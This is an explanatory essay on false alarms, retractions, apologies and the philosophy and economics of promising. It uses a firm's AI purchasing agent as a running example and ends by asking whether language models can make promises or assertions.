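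Earthquake warnings leave almost no time for a correction. ShakeAlert detects the first waves of an earthquake and is meant to warn people a few seconds before the strong shaking reaches them. If a person had to approve each warning, it would usually arrive too late. People who take cover during a false earthquake warning will notice that the ground is not moving, but people in Hawaii could learn very little from each minute that passed without an impact, because a missile might still have been in the air.

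Corrections also reach a different audience from the original warning. Hawaii's warning appeared automatically on people's phones, but only people who were online and happened to look at the right account could see the first public denial, at 8:20. Some phones never received the warning, for instance because they were switched off, and their owners might have learned of the scare only from the correction at 8:45. Sending a correction through the same system as the warning reduces this mismatch but cannot remove it, because people have moved or switched their phones on or off in the meantime.

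These cases do not show how often false warnings occur. Rosenworcel told the 2018 hearing that she had searched news reports for other false warnings because the FCC had no system for reporting them. She found a needless evacuation order and a mistaken instruction to shelter indoors, one in Iowa and the other in California. The FCC (2021) adopted rules that let FEMA and state, local and tribal governments report false alerts to it.

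### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Fowlkes, who led the FCC's public safety bureau, told Congress that Hawaii's "cry of 'wolf'" had damaged the credibility of alerts, but she gave no measurements. The idea is plausible, and laboratory work supports part of it. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which researchers threatened people with an electric shock and then cancelled it. When threatened again, people showed weaker physical signs of fear, though someone less frightened by a warning may still act on it.

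Tornadoes provide better evidence about behaviour, because American forecasters issue many tornado warnings and most are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local share of warnings that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected and injured 14% to 32% more. The study could not determine whether the victims had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that its calculations missed.

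Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such relationship. It also found that people who *believed* false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter.

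Both surveys found that people had a poor idea of how often local warnings were false. This is a problem for the simplest version of the cry-wolf theory, in which people keep count of false alarms and gradually lose trust. People who remember many false alarms may also pay the most attention to warnings, which would help explain the surprising result in the southeast.

Studies of hurricanes also give some reason for optimism. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter asked coastal residents how they responded to two hurricanes in 1996. An unnecessary evacuation order for the first had little effect on whether people evacuated for the second. But residents had days to follow the forecasts and form their own opinions, and people do not have that much time when a tornado or missile is minutes away.

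The number of false alarms may matter less than how officials explain the risk. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference, but telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. The participants risked only a penalty in an experiment, so their choices may not predict what a family would do in a storm.

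The false nuclear alert in Ontario led many people to prepare for a real accident. Residents near the province's nuclear plants can order free potassium iodide pills, which protect the thyroid from some radiation. The supplier normally received between 100 and 200 orders a month, but it received more than 32,000 in the two days after the alert. People may have wanted the pills because they expected the authorities to handle a real accident badly, so the increase does not show that they trusted the alert system more than before.

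Repeated false alarms probably make some people less likely to act, but the effect is inconsistent and seems too small to justify withholding warnings whenever there is doubt. Hawaii's case is harder to judge because residents had no accurate missile warnings to compare with the false one. Weather forecasters can also explain a false alarm by saying that storms are unpredictable, but Hawaii's agency had to admit that it sent the warning by mistake, which gives people a reason to doubt the agency the next time it tells them to take shelter.

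## What corrections, retractions and apologies repair

Hawaii sent a correction to tell people that no missile was coming. People also send follow-up messages to try to take something back, such as a promise, an accusation or an insult. How well these attempts work depends on what the first message did and on whether its recipient cooperates.

### Annulling, retracting and amending

In *Actually, Scratch That!*, the philosopher Laura Caponetto distinguishes three ways of undoing what someone has done by speaking. *Annulment* applies to an act that never worked, although people thought it had. If a fake priest conducts a wedding and the fraud comes to light, the couple learn that they were never married. *Retraction* ends an act that did work. In November 2000, Al Gore conceded the American presidential election to George W. Bush, then took the concession back as the count in Florida tightened.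 *Amendment* adjusts an act without ending it. Someone who says "I'm asking you" and then "I'm begging you" has turned a request into a plea, which gives the hearer a stronger reason to help. An amendment can also weaken an act by turning a firm claim into a guess, for example.

On Caponetto's account, people can retract only their own acts, only while those acts still have force, and only if they make the retraction clear to the right audience. People cannot take back a promise by saying so only to themselves. Retracting also means admitting to having performed the act. In the film *All About Eve*, a playwright denies a promise rather than retracting it when he tells his wife that he never promised an actress a part and only said she would be fine for it. A firm would find it much harder to deny a promise it had sent by email.

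Caponetto describes retraction as retrospective but not retroactive. Suppose the firm promises on Monday to pay its supplier's deposit on Friday, and on Wednesday the supplier agrees to let it take the promise back. From Wednesday the firm is no longer obliged to pay. But it was still obliged to on Tuesday, when the supplier ordered steel because it was expecting the money. The retraction does not cancel the steel order, show that the supplier was wrong to place it, or automatically end any anger the supplier feels about the change of plan.

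### What the speaker has to do afterwards

Quill Kukla and Dan Steinberg have proposed a more demanding account of retraction. As Kukla explains it in *The Ethics of Retraction*, a speaker must undo the main change that the original act made to people's rights and duties, and also convincingly stop acting like someone entitled to perform that act. A manager who retracts an order and then scolds a worker for not obeying it fails the second requirement.

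Kukla and Steinberg describe a technology executive who says publicly that women don't make good programmers, retracts the remark under pressure and goes on hiring only men. They think the retraction fails. Caponetto disagrees. She argues that a reporter would be out of line to demand evidence for the remark later, because the executive has withdrawn it. She thinks the hiring shows instead that the executive was insincere in saying "I was wrong". Caponetto seems right that the executive no longer has to defend the remark, but the retraction has changed nothing for a woman applying for a job there, who cares more about whom the executive hires.

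Kukla also stresses how much remains after a successful retraction. Someone whose invitation to a party has been withdrawn is not in the same position as someone who was never invited. A retraction may not remove people's reasons for believing a claim, either. Kukla discusses an imaginary scientist who blames a paint factory for killing trout, then retracts the claim when the company considers him for a well-paid job. Anyone who knows about the job has as much reason as before to suspect the factory.

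According to Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024), in *Nevermind*, a retraction is only a proposal that the audience can reject. Kukla finds this too weak for easy cases, since a person who says "I withdraw the question" has usually withdrawn it. The proposal view fits better where the first message gave the other side something it may want to keep.

### An order, an insult, an acceptance and an accusation

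Suppose a manager at the firm orders a warehouse worker to scrap 50 old valves. If the worker turns out to be employed by another company, the order was void because the manager had no authority over them. If the order was valid, the manager can retract it without asking anyone, or soften it into a request. A retraction that arrives when the worker has scrapped 20 valves saves the other 30, but once all 50 are scrapped, the order has been carried out and can no longer be retracted.

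An insult may do all its damage at once. If the firm's agent calls the supplier's sales manager incompetent in an email to her whole team, the firm can withdraw the claim, but the email has already humiliated her. Kukla thinks a slur spoken directly to its target may be impossible to retract, for much the same reason.

*How slurs enact norms, and how to retract them* (Marques, 2024) examines cases in which people wrongly took a remark as derogatory and many of the speakers retracted it or apologised anyway. On Caponetto's account, such a speaker has no insult to take back. Retracting or apologising may still help, because the people who felt insulted learn that the speaker did not mean to demean them.

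The firm's acceptance of the supplier's quote is harder to retract than an order because it gives the supplier rights against the firm. Caponetto observes that ending a contract by agreement requires the other party's consent, not just one party's announcement. The firm cannot get around this by amending "we accept" to "we hope to buy", because that would take away the same rights. The acceptance could be annulled if, for example, the supplier had already withdrawn the quote, leaving the firm nothing to accept.

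Even if a supplier agrees to cancel, it may already have turned another customer away. In a similar example from Kukla, an employer offers someone a job out of favouritism. Making the offer is wrong, but withdrawing it may also be wrong once the person has planned their life around it.

The last case is a false accusation. Another company asks the firm for a reference on the supplier, and the agent replies that the supplier's pumps broke down because the supplier had fitted them with used seals. In fact the firm's own mechanic had installed the pumps badly. Kukla argues that an apology cannot repair a false accusation while it still stands, so the accuser has to retract it. The firm therefore has to write to the other company as well as to the supplier, or the other company will go on believing the accusation. Even then, the other company may not accept the retraction, because people are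 often unwilling to let go of an accusation.

### Why people keep using information they know is false

Even people who accept a correction may continue to reason from the original claim. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, a name from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). In their best-known experiment, American students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that might have started with a short circuit in a storage closet. One group read that someone had carelessly left flammable materials in the closet, and later that it had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group referred to the flammable materials more often when answering questions about the fire.

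The difference was large: *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within them, was 1.52. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average member of the first group would score higher than about 94% of the control group.

Later work points to a smaller effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four explanations. Those who had read the false report gave an average of 21.7 of the 60 points to explanations based on it, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The effect size was *d* = 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly as large as the original. The control group's score suggests that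 people may suspect flammable materials in a closet even when no one has mentioned them.

Another attempt, by Connor Desai and Reimers in 2019, found no difference between the groups in two experiments. Their control group did not read the false report, but did read a correction stating that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. Connor Desai and Reimers suspected that this wording had given the control group the false idea. If so, a correction can spread a falsehood to people who had never heard it. Laurent and colleagues suggest instead that having to spend at least ten seconds on each message may have made participants think harder about the correction, which made it more effective.

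Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that corrections partly work. As Laurent and colleagues summarise them, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) found that information generally keeps a small influence after it is corrected, and Walter and Murphy (2018) found that corrections moderately reduce belief in it. A correction is therefore worth sending, even though it may not undo all of the original message's effect.

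One proposed explanation is that the false claim and the correction both stay in memory and compete. A reminder can bring back the claim automatically, and the person has to recall the correction to counteract it. If someone at the company that asked for the reference sees a leaking pump a year later, they may think of used seals before they remember that the firm withdrew the accusation.

Correcting a false report quickly doesn't seem to solve this problem. In Johnson and Seifert's experiments, people who read the correction immediately drew as many conclusions from the false report as those who read it later. A fast correction is still useful when people may act before it arrives, as they did in Hawaii.

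The content of the correction may matter more. In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert reported that people kept using discredited information if it explained what had happened, but not if the story had only mentioned it in passing. This may be why it helps to provide another explanation. A company told only that "the supplier did not use old seals" still does not know why the pumps failed, so the correction could add that "our mechanic installed them incorrectly." Laurent and colleagues also recommend repeating corrections, though participants in their own experiment read only once that the closet had been empty and never learned what had caused the fire.

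### Trust after a broken promise and after a lie

The supplier may believe the correction and still not want to deal with the firm again. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, compares two friends who borrow a rented film. One forgets to return it, while the other says he has returned it, but you then see it on top of his television. Most people would be more reluctant to lend the second friend anything else.

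Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested this difference with a game about trust. In each of several rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The participant gained by passing if the partner returned a fair share, but a selfish partner could keep all $18.

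The researchers controlled the partner's behaviour. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9, half of the total, from the third round onwards. Half of the participants had received messages before the first two rounds saying that the partner would return a substantial amount, so they were deceived as well as badly treated. Before the third round, some participants received a promise of better behaviour, an apology or both. The apology began, "I really screwed up, I shouldn't have done that."

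A consistent run of fair returns effectively restored trust among participants who had been treated badly but not deceived, and a promise to behave better significantly sped up the recovery. Among those who had also been deceived, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and repeated fair returns. The earlier lies also made the promise less effective. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this because a lie reveals intention. Someone who gets no money back may imagine an innocent reason, but a false assurance beforehand makes the act look deliberate.

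This suggests that the firm would do less lasting harm by missing Friday's deposit than by writing "We have sent the deposit" when it has not. An AI agent could send that sentence without anyone at the firm intending to deceive, for example because it misread an error from the bank as a confirmation. Like the participants in the game, the supplier would see only that the email was untrue, and might reasonably suspect a lie.

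The participants were playing for a few dollars with a stranger, and "never" covers only the rounds they played. A supplier that has worked with the firm for ten years has more evidence about its character, and also more to lose. The limited apology expressed regret and self-criticism, but it offered no compensation or explanation and did not ask for forgiveness. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a more encouraging earlier experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan (1999). It used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. After one side had betrayed the other, apologies and offers of penance restored cooperation.

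The effect of an apology also depends on the type of offence. In a study by Kim and colleagues (2004), which Schweitzer and colleagues also describe, people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation that she had filed an incorrect tax return. They trusted her more if she apologised when accused of incompetence, but more if she denied the accusation when it was of dishonesty. Competent people make mistakes, so admitting to one is less damaging than admitting to dishonesty, which implies a bad character. Denial is still a poor choice for a firm that lied by email, because it would be a second deception and the supplier can produce the message.

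Another reason Kukla doubts apologies is that it isn't clear how admitting responsibility repairs the harm. In Kukla's view, apologies create opportunities for repair but do not themselves provide it, and people can sometimes rebuild a relationship without any expression of remorse if the offender undoes the damage. A retraction can also be the wrong response. Someone whose bad advice has cost a friend a lot of money should apologise and help with the loss rather than say "I take back that advice", which sounds like an attempt to escape responsibility.

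### When an AI agent apologises

Suppose the firm's agent discovers that its accusation about the seals was false and writes to the supplier, "We are very sorry." Schweitzer and colleagues treat an apology as an admission of blame and regret, and note that it works only if recipients see it as sincere. A supplier that knows software wrote the email may doubt that anyone at the firm feels regret or even knows about the accusation. Participants in the trust game thought the apology came from the player who had taken their money, so the results don't show how they would have reacted to an apology from a machine.

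The main obstacle may not be that the words are free to produce. The participants knew that their partner could send messages for free, and a promise still helped to restore trust when the partner had not lied before. The supplier can also check a later payment or a fair delivery record, whoever or whatever wrote the apology. The difficulty is greater with sincerity, because the supplier cannot check whether someone at the firm is sorry. A telephone call from the manager who supervises the agent would at least show that a person had made an effort.

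A retraction depends less on feelings than an apology does. On Caponetto's account, one representative of an organisation can take back what another said on its behalf. When Amnesty International withdrew an award from Aung San Suu Kyi in 2018, its secretary general signed the letter, although he had not held that post when Amnesty gave her the award in 2009. By the same reasoning, a manager could retract what the agent wrote, and the agent could retract what a manager wrote if it had authority to speak for the firm. The company that received the false reference mainly needs to know that the firm no longer stands by it and why the pumps really failed.

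## How a promise binds and who can end it

The firm can withdraw its accusation about the seals without asking anyone, but it needs the supplier's agreement to get out of its promise to pay on Friday. The firm created an obligation when it wrote "The deposit will reach you on Friday".

### What makes the sentence a promise

Searle's *What is a Speech Act?* (1965) built on Austin's work by listing nine conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a sincere promise. The table applies them to the firm's sentence.

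| Condition | The sentence about the deposit |
|---|---|
| 1. Speaker and hearer can communicate normally, and nobody is joking, acting or under threat | Both companies understand English, and this is ordinary business |
| 2. The speaker expresses some content | The deposit arrives on Friday |
| 3. The content is a future act by the speaker | The firm pays in time for Friday |
| 4. The hearer would prefer the speaker to do it, and the speaker believes this | The supplier wants the money, and the firm knows it |
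| 5. It is not obvious to both that the speaker would do it anyway | Customers sometimes pay late |
| 6. The speaker intends to do it | The firm plans to pay |
| 7. The speaker intends the words to create an obligation | The firm means to commit itself to Friday |
| 8. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise 6 and 7 through the conventional meaning of the words | The firm expects the supplier to read the sentence as a commitment |
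| 9. Under the rules of the language, people use the sentence correctly and sincerely only when 1 to 8 hold | Doubtful, since the same sentence can be a forecast |

A bank clerk's forecast of the payment fails condition 3 because the payment is not the clerk's own act, and condition 7 because the clerk does not intend to take on an obligation. The firm's case is slightly awkward, because its bank will make the transfer. Searle holds that a person cannot promise that someone else will do something, but can promise to see that they do it. The firm's sentence makes sense as a promise to see that the bank makes the transfer.

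"We intend to pay on Friday" comes closer to a promise. It can meet the first six conditions, but the firm is not trying to put itself under an obligation. If the firm changes its mind on Wednesday, it has not broken its word, though the supplier may be annoyed.

Searle limited his analysis to explicit promises, which is why the firm's sentence does not clearly meet condition 9. "We promise to pay the deposit by Friday" would meet it. The supplier has to rely on the context to read the actual sentence as a promise. A firm that did not want to commit itself could write "We expect the deposit to reach you on Friday".

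Condition 4 separates promises from threats. A teacher who "promises" you a failing grade if your paper is late is really giving a warning. Searle thinks people use the word "promise" in such cases because it is one of the strongest expressions of commitment in English. Condition 5 requires a promise to have a point. A happily married man who promises not to leave his wife in the next week will probably worry her.

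A firm that promises to pay without intending to still makes a promise, and Searle adjusts condition 6 to allow for this. The speaker need not intend to act, but must intend the words to make them *responsible* for intending to act. This explains why "I promise to pay, but I don't intend to" sounds absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using Austin's terms, calls an insincere promise an *abuse*, a speech act that the speaker performs badly, and a bet that nobody accepts a *misfire*, because no bet takes place.

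Condition 7 is harder on the hearer because, in Searle's view, a speaker can prove they made no promise by showing that they never meant to take on an obligation. His example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who did not promise to marry a woman because he had no such intention. But the supplier sees only the firm's words and may already have acted on them. The condition also raises the question of whether software can have such an intention.

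### A promise has to reach its addressee

Searle describes a promise made in the hearer's presence. The German philosopher Adolf Reinach's 1913 theory applies more easily to email. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adolf Reinach*, he thought that promises, commands, requests and apologies all have a "need of being heard". In his theory, a promise gives the addressee a claim and the speaker an obligation only once the addressee has registered it.

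Reinach was arguing against the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who held that someone who promises to be at the pub at five is expressing a belief about their own intention. Reinach thought that a promise, unlike a report of an intention, is meant to create claims and obligations. He was stricter than Searle about sincerity, since he thought that a promise made without the intention to keep it is not a promise. That seems wrong in the supplier's case, because the supplier would have no promise to complain about if the firm had been lying.

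Suppose the firm sends the email on Monday and the supplier has not opened it by Wednesday. On Reinach's view, the firm is not yet obliged to pay on Friday, so it could call and name a different day without asking the supplier to release it.

This view is less plausible if the firm spends the deposit money on Thursday and the supplier doesn't open the email until Friday morning. The obligation would begin only when the firm could no longer meet it, and spending the money would have broken no promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes Hallie Liberto's argument, based on cases of absent or delayed recipients, that an obligation can begin before the recipient's uptake. On her view, the firm may already have been bound on Thursday. This seems the better answer when the sender has done everything it needs to and is only waiting for the recipient to read the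 message.

Suppose the agent emails a promise to the supplier but mistypes the address, and the email reaches a stranger. *Private Law beyond the Law* (2025) explains Reinach's view that a promise directly gives rights only to the person promised. The stranger therefore has no claim, and neither does the supplier, because it hasn't received the promise. If the stranger forwards the email to the supplier, the promise has arguably reached its addressee.

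A harder case arises if the agent chooses the wrong entry from a list and writes to a second supplier that had also quoted €18 for 400 units. That company would reasonably think the firm was addressing it. Whether the firm has made it a promise depends on whether the firm's private intention counts for more than the message's apparent meaning. The requirement that a promise be heard does not settle that question.

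### Where the obligation comes from

Searle compares asking how a promise can create an obligation with asking how a touchdown can create six points. In each case a rule makes one thing count as another. This explains how promising works, but not why anyone is morally required to follow the rule. Reinach thought that no further explanation was possible, and that looking for one was like trying to explain why 1 × 1 = 1. *Private Law beyond the Law* objects that it takes a moral argument to show that anyone actually has a right, however clear the concept of that right is.

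T. M. Scanlon's argument begins with the expectations that a promisor raises. He thinks we have a duty not to manipulate people unfairly, and that breaking a promise is much like deceiving the person who received it. His Principle F sets out when such a duty arises. For the deposit, its conditions are:

1. the firm voluntarily and intentionally leads the supplier to expect payment on Friday, unless the supplier consents to something else;
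2. the firm knows that the supplier wants to be assured of this;
3. the firm acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe that it has succeeded;
4. the supplier knows that the firm has these intentions and beliefs;
5. the firm intends the supplier to know this, and knows that it does;
6. the supplier knows that the firm has this knowledge and intention.

The firm must then pay on Friday unless it has a special justification or the supplier agrees that it need not pay. A promise sent by email may not meet condition 5, because the firm does not know what the supplier knows until someone replies.

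Critics say this approach is circular. The supplier expects the money because the firm has promised it and promises are binding, but on Scanlon's account the promise is binding only because the supplier expects the money. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, who pressed this objection, proposed a combined theory. In their combined theory, the social practice of promising gives the supplier a reason to trust the firm, and a firm that breaks its promise wrongs the supplier in particular because it betrays that trust. This avoids the circle, but Scanlon had hoped to explain promises without relying on a social practice.

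Abraham Roth instead suggests that the supplier accepts the promise by *intending* that the firm pay, and that people do not need evidence to believe that what they intend will happen. For example, someone who intends to take a walk can reasonably believe that they will. The comparison is weak because the supplier does not control the firm's bank account and would be wise to check the firm's payment record. In *Promising by Normative Assurance*, Passi (2023) argues that the firm assures the supplier of what the parties owe each other (the normative situation), not of payment.

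Joseph Raz and David Owens explain promising as the use of a power to bind oneself by communicating the intention to do so. Raz calls this a *normative power*, an ability to change rights and duties by an act meant to change them. People have this power, on his view, because it is valuable to them, since promises let them commit themselves to others and so cooperate more easily. Owens thinks that people also value authority for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and I may want that right even if I don't care about knowing whether you will turn up.

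David Hume mocked an earlier version of this idea. He compared creating a duty by an act of will to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words change bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ. The modern reply is that the power to create a duty comes from human interests, not from the words. Consent works in a similar way, and few people are puzzled that a homeowner can give a visitor permission to enter by saying "come in."

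Even if a power would be valuable, it may not follow that people have it. I might find it very useful to cancel my debts by announcement, but I cannot. Raz could answer that such a power would harm creditors and so would not be valuable overall, whereas a power to bind oneself mostly benefits both sides. That answer seems good enough for the firm's promise, which the supplier wanted.

### A promise that nobody relied on

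The theories differ on cases where the supplier does not act on the promise, or does not even believe it. The table includes Judith Jarvis Thomson's stricter form of the expectation theory, in which a promise is an invitation to plan around what the promisor will do. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, breaking a promise is wrong under such theories only if the promisee suffers some loss.

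| What happened before the firm failed to pay | Scanlon: wrong? | Thomson: wrong? | Raz and Owens: wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier believed the promise and lost money by ordering steel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier believed the promise but changed no plans and lost nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| The supplier did not believe the promise, because the firm had broken so many | Not by Principle F | No | Yes |

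Scanlon discusses a similar case of a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes a new one. An expectation theorist must either accept that this person has no obligation to keep the new promise or find another source for the obligation. The first option would let a firm escape its duties by being unreliable often enough. The power theory handles this case better, since the supplier can insist on payment whether or not it expected any. But the expectation theory better explains why failing to pay is worse when the supplier has ordered the steel.

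### Do people keep promises for their own sake?

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested whether promises change what people do when breaking them carries no penalty. In the main version of their game, player A could end the game with $5 for each player or trust player B. If A trusted B, then B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. Because of the die, an A who received nothing could not be sure that B had been selfish.

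When the players could not communicate, 20 of 45 Bs (44%) chose to roll. When B could first write A a message in their own words, 28 of 42 (67%) did. The share of As who trusted B rose from 56% to 74%.

Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting people down. In a simple version, let *q* be how likely B thinks A believes it is that B will roll. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, so a B who keeps the money thinks they are disappointing A by 10*q* dollars. If *g* measures how much B minds each dollar of disappointment, B rolls when:

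> 10 > 14 − 10*gq*

If B's *g* is 0.6 and *q* is 50%, keeping the money feels like getting $11, so B keeps it. If a promise raises *q* to 80%, keeping the money feels like getting $9.20, so B rolls. On this account, the promise works entirely by changing what B thinks A expects.

Bs who thought that A expected more were indeed more likely to roll. But a B who had already decided to roll may have assumed that A expected it, which weakens this evidence. The Bs may also have wanted to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure to rule out the influence of an outside observer, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

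Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from the expectation it creates. Pairs of players exchanged messages before they knew which of them would choose how to divide the money. He then switched the partners in half of the pairs. The player who made the choice knew about the switch and could read any promises the new partner had received from their previous partner. The new partner did not know, and so had the same reason to expect generosity as someone whose partner had stayed.

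In Vanberg's experiment, players who had promised to be generous to their current partner chose the generous option 73% of the time, compared with 54% when someone else had made that partner the promise. The recipients' expectations could not explain the gap, so Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own word. His experiment does not rule out an additional effect of expectations, because he varied who had made the promise but did not separately vary what the recipients expected.

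How people express a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players could send either a bare promise or no message. They behaved much as players did when nobody could send anything. A preference for keeping one's word should have made the bare promise effective, unless players felt that a ready-made sentence was not really *their* word. Charness and Dufwenberg interpreted the results as evidence mainly for guilt aversion, with some support for a dislike of lying.

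Vanberg's result fits the power theory better than the expectation theory, but it is evidence about motives. People's sense of being bound by their word might not match whether they are bound.

### Why the supplier holds the power of release

If the firm could release itself from its promise, it would have to pay only as long as it wanted to, so it would not be bound. Thomas Hobbes made this point about promises to oneself, arguing that someone who can bind himself can also release himself, and so is not bound. Some philosophers reply that certain vows to oneself cannot be revoked, while others look for a way a person can be bound despite being able to release himself. The firm's case is easier because it made its promise to another company.

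Both theories also explain why the power belongs to the supplier in particular. Scanlon's principle protects the supplier's wish for assurance, so the duty ends if the supplier no longer wants the firm to pay on Friday. On the power theory, the promise gives the supplier authority over this one decision. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the promisee as having "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will. The supplier can therefore insist on payment or release the firm from its promise.

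The supplier also has a say at the beginning. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which does not take effect if the other person refuses it. If the supplier replied that it did not want a deposit, the firm would have tried to make a promise and failed.

The firm cannot release itself by emailing the supplier, "Unless we hear from you, we will pay on Monday instead," because the supplier's silence may mean only that nobody has read the email. An outsider cannot release the firm either. A steel company that the supplier owes money has an interest in Friday's deposit, but the firm promised it nothing, so the steel company can neither release the firm nor stop the supplier from doing so.

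### Commitments that software can track

In the 1990s the computer scientist Munindar Singh turned these ideas into a model for programs that deal with each other. A commitment has four parts:

> C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)

The debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition holds. The firm attached no condition to the deposit, so its promise is C(firm, supplier, true, deposit arrives by Friday). If it had written "We will pay within two days of your confirming the order", the firm would owe the money only once the supplier had met the condition by confirming.

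Six operations change a commitment:

| Operation | Who performs it | What it does to the deposit promise |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The firm promises the deposit |
| Discharge | Debtor | The deposit arrives by Friday, and the commitment ends |
| Cancel | Debtor | The firm announces that it will not pay |
| Release | Creditor | The supplier lets the firm off |
| Assign | Creditor | The supplier transfers its claim to a finance company, which the firm must now pay |
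| Delegate | Debtor | The firm passes the duty to its parent company |

In Singh's model, a debtor such as the firm can cancel its own commitment, but other rules govern when it may do so and what it then owes, such as a fee or a new commitment. If the supplier releases the firm instead, the firm owes nothing. A program that recorded both cancellation and release as "ended" would not show whether the supplier had agreed.

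Once the supplier has assigned its claim to the finance company, only the finance company can release the firm from paying. Delegating the firm's duty to pay needs more care, because a promise is worth less if it comes from a company with no money. A sensible set of rules would require the supplier's agreement before a new debtor replaced the firm.

Singh was responding to standards that defined a message's meaning by the sender's state of mind. The best known came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for software agents. A program that sends a FIPA *inform* message is supposed to believe the content and to intend the receiver to believe it too. FIPA defined *agree*, the message for agreeing to do something, as informing the receiver that the sender intends to do it. This is close to Husserl's account of promising, and Reinach's objection applies. If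 the firm's program truthfully reports on Monday that it intends to pay and drops the intention on Wednesday, it has broken no rule in FIPA's definition.

Singh also objected that companies can't check whether another company's program is following the standard, because they can't inspect its beliefs. A commitment is easier to check. On Saturday, the supplier can tell whether the firm has kept its promise from just the email, any later release and its own bank statement.

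The supplier can't tell from the bank statement whether the firm was lying on Monday or ran out of money on Thursday. The supplier would want to know, because a lie did more lasting damage to trust in the game that Schweitzer and colleagues studied.

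## Whether an AI agent can promise or assert

On Searle's account, people who make a promise intend to take on an obligation. When the firm's purchasing agent wrote "The deposit will reach you on Friday", perhaps nobody at the firm had that intention, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have it. If neither a person nor the agent intended to commit the firm, the sentence may only look like a promise. The firm may still wrong the supplier if no money arrives, because people can owe each other things they never promised.

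### The sceptical argument

Sceptics about machine speech acts rely on two premises:

1. A speaker can perform a speech act only with a certain capacity, such as forming intentions about an audience or answering for what they say.
2. Language models lack that capacity.

If both are true, a model's output is not a speech act, however much it resembles one. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), general discussions tend to focus on reasons for this conclusion, or for the weaker one that models can make assertions but perform no other speech acts.

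### Intentions about an audience

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes the philosopher Paul Grice's influential account of assertion. On this account, a buyer who asserts "We had budgeted €21" intends the supplier to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. Ants that happen to trace the same sentence in sand have no such intentions, so they assert nothing.

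It is less clear that language models resemble the ants. Williams and Bayne cite a 2024 study that found patterns of internal activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false, which suggests that they have something like beliefs. Another team found internal states that represent tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish, and could start or interrupt a task by changing them. These states may function partly as intentions, but representing a translation task is much simpler than intending a supplier to recognise an intention.

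Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, leaves open whether models have intentions at all. He argues that they cannot have intentions *about other minds*:

1. A system that learns only from statistical patterns, with no causal assumptions built in, cannot learn what causes what.
2. Standard language models learn in this way.
3. Understanding other minds means knowing a causal theory, for example that beliefs and desires cause actions.
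4. Language models therefore have no concept of belief or intention.
5. Speakers need these concepts because every speech act involves intending a hearer to recognise an intention.

The claim about learning comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain, where rain on a given day was 71% more likely if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The likely explanation is that a drought makes people pray and also tends to come before rain. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks something that a person deliberately brings about:

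> P(rain | prayer) > P(rain) does not imply P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

The records fit both this explanation and the theory that prayer brings rain, so a system needs some further assumption or evidence to choose between them.

Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers are more optimistic about what models can learn. His argument also seems weaker for AI agents than for models trained only on text. An agent that changes a line of code and reruns a test is intervening, and developers can train agents on the results of such actions. In reply to a related point, Tiehen says that robot arms would not guarantee causal understanding. That may be right, but he needs the stronger claim that agents cannot acquire it.

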